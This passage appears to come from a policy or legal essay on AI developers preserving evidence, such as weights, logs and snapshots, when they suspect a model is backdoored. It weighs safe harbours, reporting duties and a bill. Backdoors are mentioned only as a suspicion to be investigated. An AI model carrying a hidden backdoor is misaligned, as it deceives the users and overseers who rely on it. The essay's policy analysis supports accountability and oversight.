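A safe harbour would protect a developer that preserved evidence promptly and in good faith. For example, the law could bar courts from treating the decision to take a snapshot as an admission of fault, and a regulator could reduce the fine for an unrelated reporting mistake. The protection should not extend to the weights and logs themselves, because a client harmed by the developer should be able to use them in court.

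Moran's bill similarly distinguishes a company's report from independent evidence. It also requires the Commerce Department to make timely reporting easier for developers that don't yet have all the facts. A preservation law would likewise need to tolerate honest mistakes, because developers that act on suspicion will often be wrong.

Compared with these options, a full duty would add most when a developer had good grounds for suspicion, no outsider knew, and the company preferred not to find out more. It might also discourage employees from using words like "backdoor" in emails. A regulator could respond by judging the company on the test results and warnings it had, whatever its staff called them. But if nobody kept those results, the regulator might struggle to prove that the duty had begun. Combining the duty with a safe harbour would reduce this problem, because an engineer could record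 a suspicion and take a snapshot without either counting as the company's admission of wrongdoing.
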